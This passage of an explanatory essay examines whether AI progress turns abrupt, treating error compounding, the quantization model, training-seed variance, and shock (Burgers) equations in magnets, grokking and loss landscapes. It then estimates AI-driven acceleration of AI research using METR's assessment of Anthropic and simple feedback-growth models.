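The formula also assumes that models never correct a mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a puzzle of more than a million steps by having language models vote on each step and accepting the first answer to get three votes. If each vote had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, this rule would cut the error rate per step to about 0.001% and lengthen the 50% horizon from 69 steps to about 70,000, with no improvement in the model. But voting brought only marginal gains in Sinha and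 colleagues' experiments, so its value depends on the task and how the system divides it.

A success curve doesn't steepen when errors compound at a constant rate. The 80% horizon is always ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. The two points therefore stay 1.6 doublings apart on a logarithmic axis, and every level of the curve moves at the same speed. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time could explain METR's results. But the gaps in METR's data are wider than 1.6 doublings, and Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

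Success curves alone can't show whether a model's failure rate changes during a task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves that a logistic success curve with a β of 1 or less, like those in METR's data, could also come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate. Zhao also ran four experiments on two open reasoning models. Doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate even on the first steps, which were the same in both versions of the task. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of this drop.

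If accuracy on each step falls as tasks get longer, the success curve is steeper than compounding errors alone would make it. For the curve to keep steepening, this drop in accuracy would have to grow with each generation of models. Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that at least one cause of the drop is weakening instead, since earlier mistakes no longer made reasoning models more likely to make new ones.

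### Many small jumps in a smooth average

Abrupt changes can also add up to a smooth curve. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, or *quanta*, each of which it has either learned or not. One quantum might be a fact, and another a method for adding numbers. The network learns the most useful quanta first. If the k-th most useful one helps on a share of the text proportional to k^−(α+1), the loss after n quanta is

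$$L_n \approx L_\infty + A\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where L_∞ is the loss that remains after the network has learned every quantum, and A is a constant. This is a power law like the scaling laws for real models, although every skill in it arrives suddenly. Each one is simply too small to notice. With α = 0.4, a network that has already learned 100 quanta removes only about 0.4% of its remaining excess loss by learning the next.

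To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, the network had to work out whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even. Loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped at a different time, while the average loss over all subtasks followed a smooth power law.

The pattern is less clear in real language models. In Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size. On most tokens it fell at several sizes, which Michaud and colleagues interpret as several quanta contributing to one prediction. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify quanta only after training, that many quanta don't correspond to skills a person would recognise, and that the quantization model usually treats them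 as independent, although some skills build on others.

If a task needs several skills at once, their success rates multiply. With five skills, raising each success rate from 80% to 95% raises the chance of completing the task from 33% to 77%. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) cites earlier work showing that such a combined ability can appear abruptly even when each skill improves smoothly.

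A steepening wave starts smooth and becomes abrupt, whereas the smooth curve in the quantization model consists of small jumps from the start. For average loss to drop suddenly by a large amount, models would have to learn many quanta at nearly the same scale. But the scale at which a model learns each quantum depends on how often that quantum helps predict the training text, so adding compute does not bring the quanta closer together. A developer could bunch them together by changing the training data, but the sudden drop would then result from that change rather than from scaling itself.

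### Differences between training runs

Most scaling charts show one training run at each size, so they don't show how much results vary by chance. A number called the *seed* determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers with hundreds of different seeds. In one experiment, they trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models did well and others failed, with few in between.

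An invented example shows how this can produce a jump. Suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 0%, and larger models succeed more often:

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 90% |

The average score rises fairly steadily, while the most common score jumps from 0% to 90% between sizes 2 and 3. A researcher who trains one model of each size could see the jump at any point, or see the score rise and then collapse. Zhao and colleagues found in their addition experiment that the most common result rose sharply while the average rose more gradually.

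Zhao and colleagues found the same two groups in larger models. They reset the last layers of a language model with half a billion parameters, then retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly every run scored close to zero because the model hadn't learned to answer in the required format. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored around chance or better. The two groups remained when the researchers measured loss instead of right answers, so the scoring method alone didn't create them. However, part of the ability the model gained was only knowing how to format its answers.

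*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia. Some small models never succeeded at a task that required repeating a sequence, but all ten did at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. The successful models learned the task at different points in training, and larger ones learned it earlier on average. In each case the ability appeared when the model learned which earlier tokens to use.

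As models grow, more runs end up in the successful group, but the two groups do not move towards each other, so this isn't steepening either. A developer that trains one large model sees only one of the possible results, which limits what anyone can infer from a jump between two releases. No one knows how much chance matters for the largest models, because training them dozens of times would cost too much.

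### When the threshold is in the world

Choosing a gentler metric removes a jump from the chart, but the jump may still matter in practice. A proof with one invalid step proves nothing, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit doesn't reach the right account. If a 20-step job also fails when any step is wrong, improving each step from 90% to 99% reliability raises the job's success rate from 12% to 82%, and that jump is real for whoever depends on the result. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that a metric's mathematical form isn't enough to decide whether a jump is a mirage, because what the score means for mastery of the task also matters. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise accept that the best metric depends on what people value.

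A scoring rule reflects a real threshold when partial success is worth little and mistakes are hard to find or repair. The threshold matters less when results are easy to check. If a computer can recognise a correct result, a system with a 12% success rate has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, provided the attempts are independent. Repeated attempts at METR's tasks usually all succeed or all fail, so the gain there would be smaller. Easy checking would still make AI useful for some jobs long before it could complete them reliably in one attempt.

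People can also set thresholds themselves. A hospital might refuse to use a diagnostic system until its error rate falls below that of its doctors, then introduce it in every department within a year. Use of the system would jump even though its accuracy was still improving at the same slow pace. To predict the jump, a forecaster would need to track the error rate and know the hospital's threshold, because the number of departments using the system would stay at zero until the system met it.

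## Shock equations in phase transitions and neural network training

Scoring rules, chance and real-world thresholds can all make AI progress look abrupt without steepening. In some other systems, abrupt changes follow the Burgers equation exactly. The clearest examples are phase transitions, in which a material such as a magnet or a gas changes state. Researchers have also derived the equation for neural networks, and in one case tried to apply it to training.

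### A magnet that obeys the Burgers equation

Suppose a magnet consists of N atoms that each point up (+1) or down (−1), and call their average the magnetisation, m. An external field x pushes the atoms upward, while heat makes them flip at random. If x is measured relative to the heat, an atom on its own has an average direction of tanh x. In the simplest model of a magnet, the *mean-field* or Curie–Weiss model, every atom also pulls equally on every other, which adds tm to the field that each one feels. The coupling t is the strength of this pull relative to the heat, so it rises as the magnet cools. In a very large magnet, the average has to satisfy

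$$m = \tanh(x + tm)$$

Differentiating with respect to x and then t gives

$$m_x = \frac{1 - m^2}{1 - t(1 - m^2)}, \qquad m_t = m\,m_x$$

The second equation is the inviscid Burgers equation with the sign reversed, so u = −m satisfies the usual form, u_t + u u_x = 0. The coupling t replaces time, and the field x replaces position. At zero field, the slope of m starts at 1 and grows as 1/(1 − t), just as the steepest slope of the sine wave did. It becomes infinite at t = 1, the magnet's critical point.

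| Coupling t | Slope of m at zero field | Jump in m when the field changes sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | none |
| 0.9 | 10 | none |
| 1 | infinite | none |
| 1.1 | – | 1.01 |
| 1.5 | – | 1.72 |
| 2 | – | 1.92 |

Beyond t = 1, the equation for m has three solutions at zero field, so the profile folds over. A large magnet settles into one of the two outer solutions. Even a tiny field determines which one, so m jumps when the field changes sign. Genovese and Barra (2008), in *A mechanical approach to mean field spin models*, identify this jump with a shock that stays at zero field.

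In a magnet with a finite number of atoms, N, the magnetisation never truly jumps, because it obeys the viscous Burgers equation with a viscosity of 1/(2N). At t = 1.5, the formula for the thickness of a viscous front implies that the middle 80% of the change happens over a field range of about 2.6/N, which is 0.026 for 100 atoms and 0.0000026 for a million. The larger magnet has a sharper front because its lower viscosity smooths the front less, even though the wave has had the same time to steepen in both.

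A smooth change in one quantity can therefore create a discontinuity in the response to another. In a steady field, raising the coupling doesn't make the magnetisation jump. In a field of 0.1, for example, m rises smoothly from 0.10 at t = 0 to 0.61 at t = 1 and 0.97 at t = 2. The magnetisation jumps only when t is already past 1 and the field changes from slightly negative to slightly positive. If compute corresponded to coupling, more compute would make AI more sensitive to some second input, such as the share of training data on a topic, and ability would jump only when a developer changed that input.

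Each value of the "time" t in this equation corresponds to a magnet that has already settled at one temperature, so t isn't clock time either. The equation relates these settled states to each other, but it doesn't predict how long a magnet takes to get from one to the next.

Gases can have the same structure. De Nittis and Moro (2011), in *Thermodynamic phase transitions and shock singularities*, treat the volume of a gas as the height of a wave, pressure as position and temperature as time. This works if the gas's entropy is the sum of a function of volume and a function of temperature. The van der Waals gas, a simple model of a gas that can condense into a liquid, meets this condition. At a fixed volume, a graph of its pressure against temperature is a straight line, and these lines are the characteristics. As the gas cools, each volume moves to a lower pressure. Small volumes start at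 higher pressures but move faster, so they catch up with large ones.

For hydrogen, the model's slope becomes infinite at about 33 kelvin and 13 atmospheres. Below that temperature, the volume jumps when the gas condenses. De Nittis and Moro point out that Maxwell's rule, which physicists use to find the pressure of the jump, is the equal-area rule for shocks.

### The same equation in neural networks

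The mathematics of magnets also describes some neural networks, such as the Hopfield network, which stores patterns and recalls a whole pattern when it receives part of one. *Neural Networks retrieving Boolean patterns in a sea of Gaussian ones* (2017) derives a set of Burgers equations for such a network, one for each pattern it can retrieve. These equations describe what the network recalls once its connections are fixed, not how it learns.

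Diffusion models, which generate images and other data, are another exact case. They start from random noise and remove it in small steps, using the *score* at each step to find the direction in which the noisy data would become more probable. *Score Shocks* (Sarkar, 2026) shows that for one-dimensional data and a standard way of adding noise, −2 times the score obeys the viscous Burgers equation as the noise increases.

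Suppose the training images form two clusters, cats and dogs. The score switches from pointing towards one cluster to pointing towards the other at a boundary between them. In the simplest case, once a smooth background is removed, the switch has the S-shape of a viscous front, and its width is proportional to the square of the noise level. Halving the noise makes the boundary a quarter as wide, and a half-finished image becomes less likely to switch between cat and dog. But generation runs the equation backwards, so the boundary sharpens because the model is undoing the smoothing. The sharpening also happens while a trained model produces a single image, so it can't explain when models gain new abilities.

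### Grokking as a phase transition

Training also produces sudden changes. In *grokking*, a network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, then quickly learns to get those right too. Power and colleagues showed this in 2022 with transformers that learned modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock. Researchers often call grokking a phase transition, but they disagree about which kind.

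*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) calculates how the state a small network settles into depends on its width, the amount of data and the noise in training. In one of the paper's two models, the network learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" function. At first, each neuron's overlap with the teacher fluctuates around zero. When a certain combination of data, noise and network size reaches about 30, overlaps near 1 and −1 become as likely as overlaps near zero. Some neurons move to these new values while others stay near zero, just as part of a vapour condenses into droplets while the rest remains gas.

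Physicists call such a transition *first-order*, because the new state is already far from the old one when it takes over. The magnet also undergoes a first-order transition if its field changes sign when t is above 1. The network would then be crossing an existing front, and the calculation does not require that front to have steepened beforehand.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested whether grokking gets sharper in larger systems, as magnetisation does. They trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo a prime p, and treated p as the system size. For each p, they varied the share of all possible sums that the network saw in training, and repeated each run with 50 random seeds. They measured how strongly the network's internal activity was concentrated in a few patterns.

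The change from spread-out to concentrated activity became sharper as p grew and stayed near a training share of 0.4. The differences between seeds also kept growing with p, which fits a true transition much better than a gradual change that merely looks steep. The data don't establish whether the transition is first-order or show that the Burgers equation applies. To show that it does, Bi and colleagues would have needed a second adjustable quantity and a rule like m_t = m m_x that links the two.

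In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) propose that learning is delayed because the network is trapped. They used a three-layer network with 170 parameters and two features to learn. From a random start, it learned both in about 10 epochs, or passes through the training data. When they started it in a state with only one feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then suddenly learned the other. When they started it in a state with neither, the total delay was more than 10,000 epochs.

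In the trapped state, small changes to the weights make the training objective worse, even though a better state exists further away. The network gets out only when random noise in training pushes it over the barrier. In physics, the average time τ for such an escape follows

$$\ln \tau = \ln \tau_0 + \frac{\Delta E}{T}$$

where τ₀ is a constant, ΔE is the height of the barrier and T is the strength of the noise. In training, T is proportional to the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) divided by the number of examples per adjustment. Ersoy and Wiesner varied the learning rate, and the escape times fitted the formula closely, with an R² of 0.991. The wait is therefore extremely sensitive to the learning rate. If ΔE/T is 5, halving the learning rate raises it to 10 and makes the wait about 150 times as long.

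This mechanism produces a jump without steepening. The network doesn't get gradually closer to escaping, so its past performance gives little warning. However, Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately trapped their networks, and their main experiments used networks without the nonlinear steps that real ones have. They also note that Zhang and colleagues looked for the kind of barrier Rubin and colleagues had proposed and did not find one. Zhang and colleagues instead compare grokking to the slow settling of glass.

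### Sudden learning in transformers

The best-known sudden change in language models is the formation of *induction heads*, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head predicts "B". Induction heads help a model pick up new patterns from its prompt, which is called in-context learning.

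*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads form within a narrow window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, in-context learning improves sharply and the training loss has a small bump. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), models of every size form induction heads very early if they have at least two layers and several attention heads. The jump is over long before a developer releases the model, so users never see it.

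A sudden change in the data doesn't seem to cause the jump. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces which training examples contribute most to induction heads and finds them spread evenly through training. Examples from earlier or later in training worked well as replacements for those in the critical window, and induction heads continued to develop even when 95% of the examples in that window were masked.

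In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) directly observed gradual progress behind a sudden change. They trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and add each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The loss stayed almost flat before dropping quickly, but during the flat period the model was steadily learning which input numbers to use for each answer. Multiplying its attention to the right numbers by 10 shortened the flat period, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it.

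Loss is a smooth measure, so an all-or-nothing scoring rule can't be responsible for the drop. A plot of loss against training steps tracks a single number over time, though, so it can contain a steep front but can't show a front getting steeper.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that, under idealised conditions, training a two-layer transformer changes only 19 independent combinations of its weights, however large the model is. In experiments, three of these were enough to form an induction head. One links each label to the item before it, another finds the label that matches the question, and the third outputs that label. The three always develop in the same order, and the total time they take is proportional to the square of the prompt's length.

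### A Burgers equation for the loss landscape

In *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Miyagawa (2026) tries to connect sudden changes in training to shocks mathematically. The argument starts from the *loss landscape*, which assigns a loss to every setting of a network's weights. Training is a search for points with low loss in this landscape.

Many different settings of a neural network's weights produce the same outputs. For example, a common kind of neuron, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights that lead into a ReLU and halving those that lead out of it doesn't change the network's outputs. Miyagawa first removes this redundancy by treating all equivalent settings as a single point.

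The next step smooths the landscape. If U(s) is the loss at position s, the smoothed loss is

$$u(s,\tau) = -\nu \ln\Big\langle e^{-U(s+z)/\nu}\Big\rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over random displacements z with variance ντ. The formula replaces the loss at each point with an average over its neighbourhood that gives more weight to low values. The smoothing time τ sets how far the neighbourhood extends. This formula comes from earlier work, and Chaudhari, Oberman and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Relaxation*, proved that the smoothed loss obeys a *viscous Hamilton–Jacobi equation*. In one dimension, the equation is

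$$u_\tau + \tfrac12 u_s^2 = \tfrac{\nu}{2}\,u_{ss}$$

Miyagawa extends the result to the landscape without redundant settings, and then assumes that the loss depends on only one combination of the weights, both before and after smoothing. With some further conditions on the geometry, differentiating the equation gives a viscous Burgers equation for the slope of the landscape, v = u_s:

$$v_\tau + v\,v_s = \tfrac{\nu}{2}\,v_{ss}$$

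The height of this wave is the slope of the landscape, so the slope of the wave is the landscape's curvature. Without viscosity, a shock forms at

$$\tau_b = -\frac{1}{\min U''(s)}$$

Curvature is negative on hilltops, so the sharpest hilltop determines the breaking time.

A landscape with U = cos s has a hilltop at s = 0 and a valley at s = π. Its slope is −sin s, so the wave breaks at τ = 1, when the rounded hilltop becomes a sharp ridge. By then, the curvature at the bottom of the valley has fallen from 1 to 0.5. Chaudhari and colleagues wanted the valleys to widen in this way because they were looking for a training method that finds better solutions.

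Miyagawa illustrates the theory with a network that has one input and two hidden ReLU neurons. It learned to tell positive numbers from negative ones, using 96 training points, and reached 100% accuracy. Miyagawa then took the trained network, rotated the incoming weights of one neuron through a range of angles, and calculated the loss at each angle. The last step was to smooth this slice of the landscape with different viscosities and find its greatest curvature:

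| Viscosity ν | Greatest curvature at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.66 |
| 0.10 | 4.41 |
| 0.50 | 3.33 |

Higher viscosity made the profile gentler, as the equation predicts, but so would almost any kind of smoothing. In a fully formed viscous front, ten times the viscosity would make the steepest slope ten times gentler, but here the slope fell by only 29%. The measurement also leaves out the sign of the curvature, so it doesn't distinguish hilltops, which sharpen, from valleys, which flatten.

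The experiment doesn't include a jump in ability either. The network already answered every training example correctly before the smoothing began, and only the mathematical description of its landscape changed afterwards. Miyagawa explicitly does not claim that neural network weights in general obey the Burgers equation.

### Why ordinary training does not steepen this way

In the Burgers equation, each part of the wave moves at a speed determined by its height, so the speed at a given place changes as the wave passes. In ordinary gradient descent, by contrast, the loss landscape stays fixed, and its slope at each point determines how fast and in what direction the weights move. A network that reaches a point later therefore moves just as an earlier one did, apart from random noise.

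Training also moves networks away from the places where shocks would form. The characteristics of Miyagawa's equation move uphill and meet at the hilltops, while gradient descent moves the weights downhill. In the landscape U = cos s, which has a hilltop at s = 0, a characteristic that starts at s = 0.1 comes within 0.0002 of the hilltop by τ = 1. A network that starts at the same point and follows gradient descent for one unit of time ends at s = 0.27.

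A large group of networks wouldn't form a shock either. Chaudhari and colleagues note that the density of networks at each point of the landscape obeys a linear equation. Putting twice as many networks at a point doesn't make them move faster, so the density doesn't tend to steepen.

The smoothed landscape affects training only if a developer uses a method that follows it, as Chaudhari and colleagues did. Even then, they suggest starting with the most smoothing and reducing it as training proceeds, so training passes through the equation's states in reverse order, starting with the sharpest ridges.

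Very wide networks come closer to a wave whose speed depends on the wave itself, because each neuron's movement depends on all the others. Miyagawa derives an equation for how the distribution of neurons changes. But the speed at each point depends on the whole distribution, not just its height at that point, so the breaking-time formula doesn't apply.

The assumption that one combination of weights is enough is also a strong one. Miyagawa expects it to fail for most transformers, because they have many kinds of redundancy, and recommends the Hamilton–Jacobi equation for them instead. Muşat and colleagues needed three combinations to describe a single induction head in a very simple transformer.

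Miyagawa predicts that strongly negative curvature, measured after removing redundant settings, will give better warning of sudden changes in training than ordinary curvature does. Researchers could test this by tracking this curvature throughout a run in which a network groks or forms induction heads. If a shock were approaching, the reciprocal of the most negative curvature would move towards zero at a constant rate.

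Changing the learning rate would be another test. Miyagawa converts smoothing time into training steps by multiplying it by the viscosity and dividing by the learning rate. If the landscape and viscosity stay the same, halving the learning rate should double the number of steps before the change. In Ersoy and Wiesner's account, halving it could make the wait more than a hundred times as long.

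## When AI capability sets the pace of AI progress

AI that speeds up research on its successors is the closest AI analogue to a wave whose speed depends on its height.

### A growth model with feedback

Let A stand for AI capability on a scale with no upper limit. One such scale is *effective compute*, the compute a developer would have needed to train an equally good model with the methods of some earlier year. The simplest model of feedback is

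$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{1+\varepsilon}$$

where k sets the overall pace and ε the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, g = kA^ε. If ε is zero, this rate is constant and A grows exponentially. If ε is negative, the growth rate falls as A rises. If ε is positive, the growth rate rises with A, and the solution is

$$A^{-\varepsilon} = A_0^{-\varepsilon} - \varepsilon k t$$

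where A₀ is the capability at the start. The right-hand side reaches zero, and A becomes infinite, at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\varepsilon k A_0^{\varepsilon}}$$

Each doubling of A takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next ones take:

| ε | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | A becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | never |
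| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | never |
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 41 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 24 months |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model has to fail at some point before t*. It could still be accurate for several doublings.

With ε = 1, the model becomes dA/dt = kA². The slope q of a Burgers wave satisfies dq/dt = −q², which is the same equation apart from the sign and the constant. For other values of ε, the growth rate g satisfies a similar equation, dg/dt = εg², so 1/g changes at a constant rate, as 1/q does.

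But when a wave steepens, its slope becomes infinite while its height stays bounded. In the other equation, A is a single number that corresponds to the height, and it grows without limit, so this kind of feedback is growth rather than steepening.

Automated research could still make AI's arrival in a given job feel sudden, because a success curve that moves faster passes each task sooner, even if its shape stays the same. The curve would steepen only if automated research sped up the 80% point more than the 50% point, and nothing in the growth model implies that it would.

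### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence of feedback is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

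METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, possibly because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

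METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. The estimate of AI's share, which matters most for the feedback model, therefore rests largely on METR's judgement. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

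Other explanations also fit the published scores. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while Anthropic's sped up that much only in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, since the AI agents of 2024 were too weak to help much.

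dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a one-time step at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits well. A step with no change of slope does not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could have supported that simpler story, but the unreleased models in METR's data do not.

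If the whole acceleration did come from feedback, two measurements of the growth rate would be enough to calculate t*, just as two measurements of a wave's slope give its breaking time. Suppose that a fixed number of index points always corresponds to the same percentage increase in A, and treat each of METR's averages as the growth rate in the middle of its period. The two midpoints, December 2024 and April 2026, are 16 months apart. If the growth rate rose by a factor R between them, its reciprocal reaches zero 16/(R − 1) months after the second:

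| Rise in growth rate, R | Months from April 2026 to t* | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 160 | August 2039 |
| 1.4 | 40 | August 2029 |
| 1.9 | 18 | October 2027 |
| 2.9 | 8 | December 2026 |

METR's range of estimates thus spans almost thirteen years, and its upper end implies that capability becomes infinite this month. Two averages also can't show whether the growth rate is still rising. If AI tools doubled the pace once and then stopped adding to it, the averages would look the same, but A would grow exponentially, without any t*. Distinguishing these cases requires growth rates from at least three periods, each long enough to average out differences between individual models.

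### Does automation raise research output?

Whether feedback accelerates progress depends on how its parts combine. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides it into a chain in which capability adds to research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort adds to capability. As a simple version, suppose that research labour grows as A^a, that progress grows as labour to the power b when compute is fixed, and that each gain makes the next one harder, which slows growth in proportion to A^(−φ). Then

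$$\varepsilon = ab - \varphi$$

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, progress speeds up if φ is less than 0.5 and slows down if φ is greater. Before AI did any research, a was zero, so progress kept its pace only because developers kept adding people and compute.

The value of a depends on how much research AI can do. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If the work Claude led took no human time, the same staff could complete 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much. AI also speeds up work that people lead, so the total effect could be far larger. But to make the staff ten times as productive, AI would have to speed up the other 74% of the work more than sevenfold. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which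 Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027.

Anthropic reported that each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI. Thomas Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues that this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. If coding and other work matter equally, and a researcher's output is the square root of their product, eight times the code makes the researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive, even if AI helps with nothing else.

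This holds only if the new code is as useful as the old. AI often writes more lines for the same function, and when code is easy to produce, people build things they would otherwise have skipped. If AI-written code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is 4.4-fold and researchers are 2.1 times as productive. If half of what remains has almost no value, they are 1.5 times as productive.

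Researchers' own estimates are higher. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive at the median, and that Mythos made them four times as productive on average. For the second claim to be true, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Anthropic would have to find its AI as useful as having all its technical employees do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true figure at about 1.6. Todd calculated that this would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.2, because progress also depends on compute.

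Randomised trials could replace such guesses, but they have become harder to run. METR's trial with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 found that AI tools slowed them down by 20%. When METR tried again with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) says that this probably made the measured benefit too small, since the developers who gained most stayed away. METR also had trouble timing tasks when a developer ran several AI agents at once.

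METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The pilot supports the claim that better AI makes researchers faster, but it used a single task with an easily measured result. It also compared the two models only with each other, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

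### Do ideas get harder to find?

Researchers usually make the easiest improvements first, so when φ is above zero, a one-time boost to research wears off, and AI has to keep adding labour to maintain the faster pace. Suppose AI quadruples research labour and b is 0.5, so that progress doubles in speed. If φ is 0.3 and nothing else grows, progress is back to its original speed by the time A has increased tenfold.

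Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, includes this effect in an estimate of how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Effective compute grows through both better methods and more training compute. If both contribute equally and training compute doesn't speed up, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If methods contribute two-thirds of the growth, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally to finding better methods, so b is 0.5 and the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for methods, which means researchers must be working 4 to 9 times as fast.

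Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because Anthropic has already used up some of the easier ideas during its period of faster progress. This is close to the twelvefold benefit that Anthropic staff have informally reported, but far above Greenblatt's 1.6 for Mythos. Improvements in the later models could explain part of the difference. AI may also have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or the acceleration may have been less than twofold. If overall progress sped up by a factor of only 1.3, methods would have to improve about 1.5 times as fast, and labour a little over twice as fast, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

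*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that once AI automates AI research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress considerably. In the formula above, this corresponds to ab > φ. A *software intelligence explosion* is such an acceleration that comes from better methods, without any increase in computing hardware.

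Diminishing returns can also vary over time. Davidson observes that some recent progress came from research becoming easier, as when reinforcement learning opened up a new source of improvement. That suggests a smaller φ than past data would imply, at least for a while. But if easier research explains part of the recent acceleration, AI assistance explains less of it. A forecaster who credits both with the full speed-up would count the same evidence twice and overestimate ε.

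### Does compute for experiments become the bottleneck?

Researchers have to test their ideas, and large tests use a lot of compute. If AI supplies unlimited labour while compute for experiments stays fixed, the result depends on how easily labour can stand in for compute. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. A common formula for research progress Y, with labour L and experiment compute C equally important and both equal to 1 today, is

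$$Y = \left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho} + \tfrac12 C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac1\sigma$$

With σ = 1 it becomes √(LC), which is Cotra's assumption. If C stays at 1, more labour raises the speed of progress as follows:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | unlimited |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | unlimited |

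When σ is below 1, compute limits progress no matter how much AI labour is added. As progress approaches this limit, b falls towards zero, and ε becomes negative if ideas are getting harder to find.

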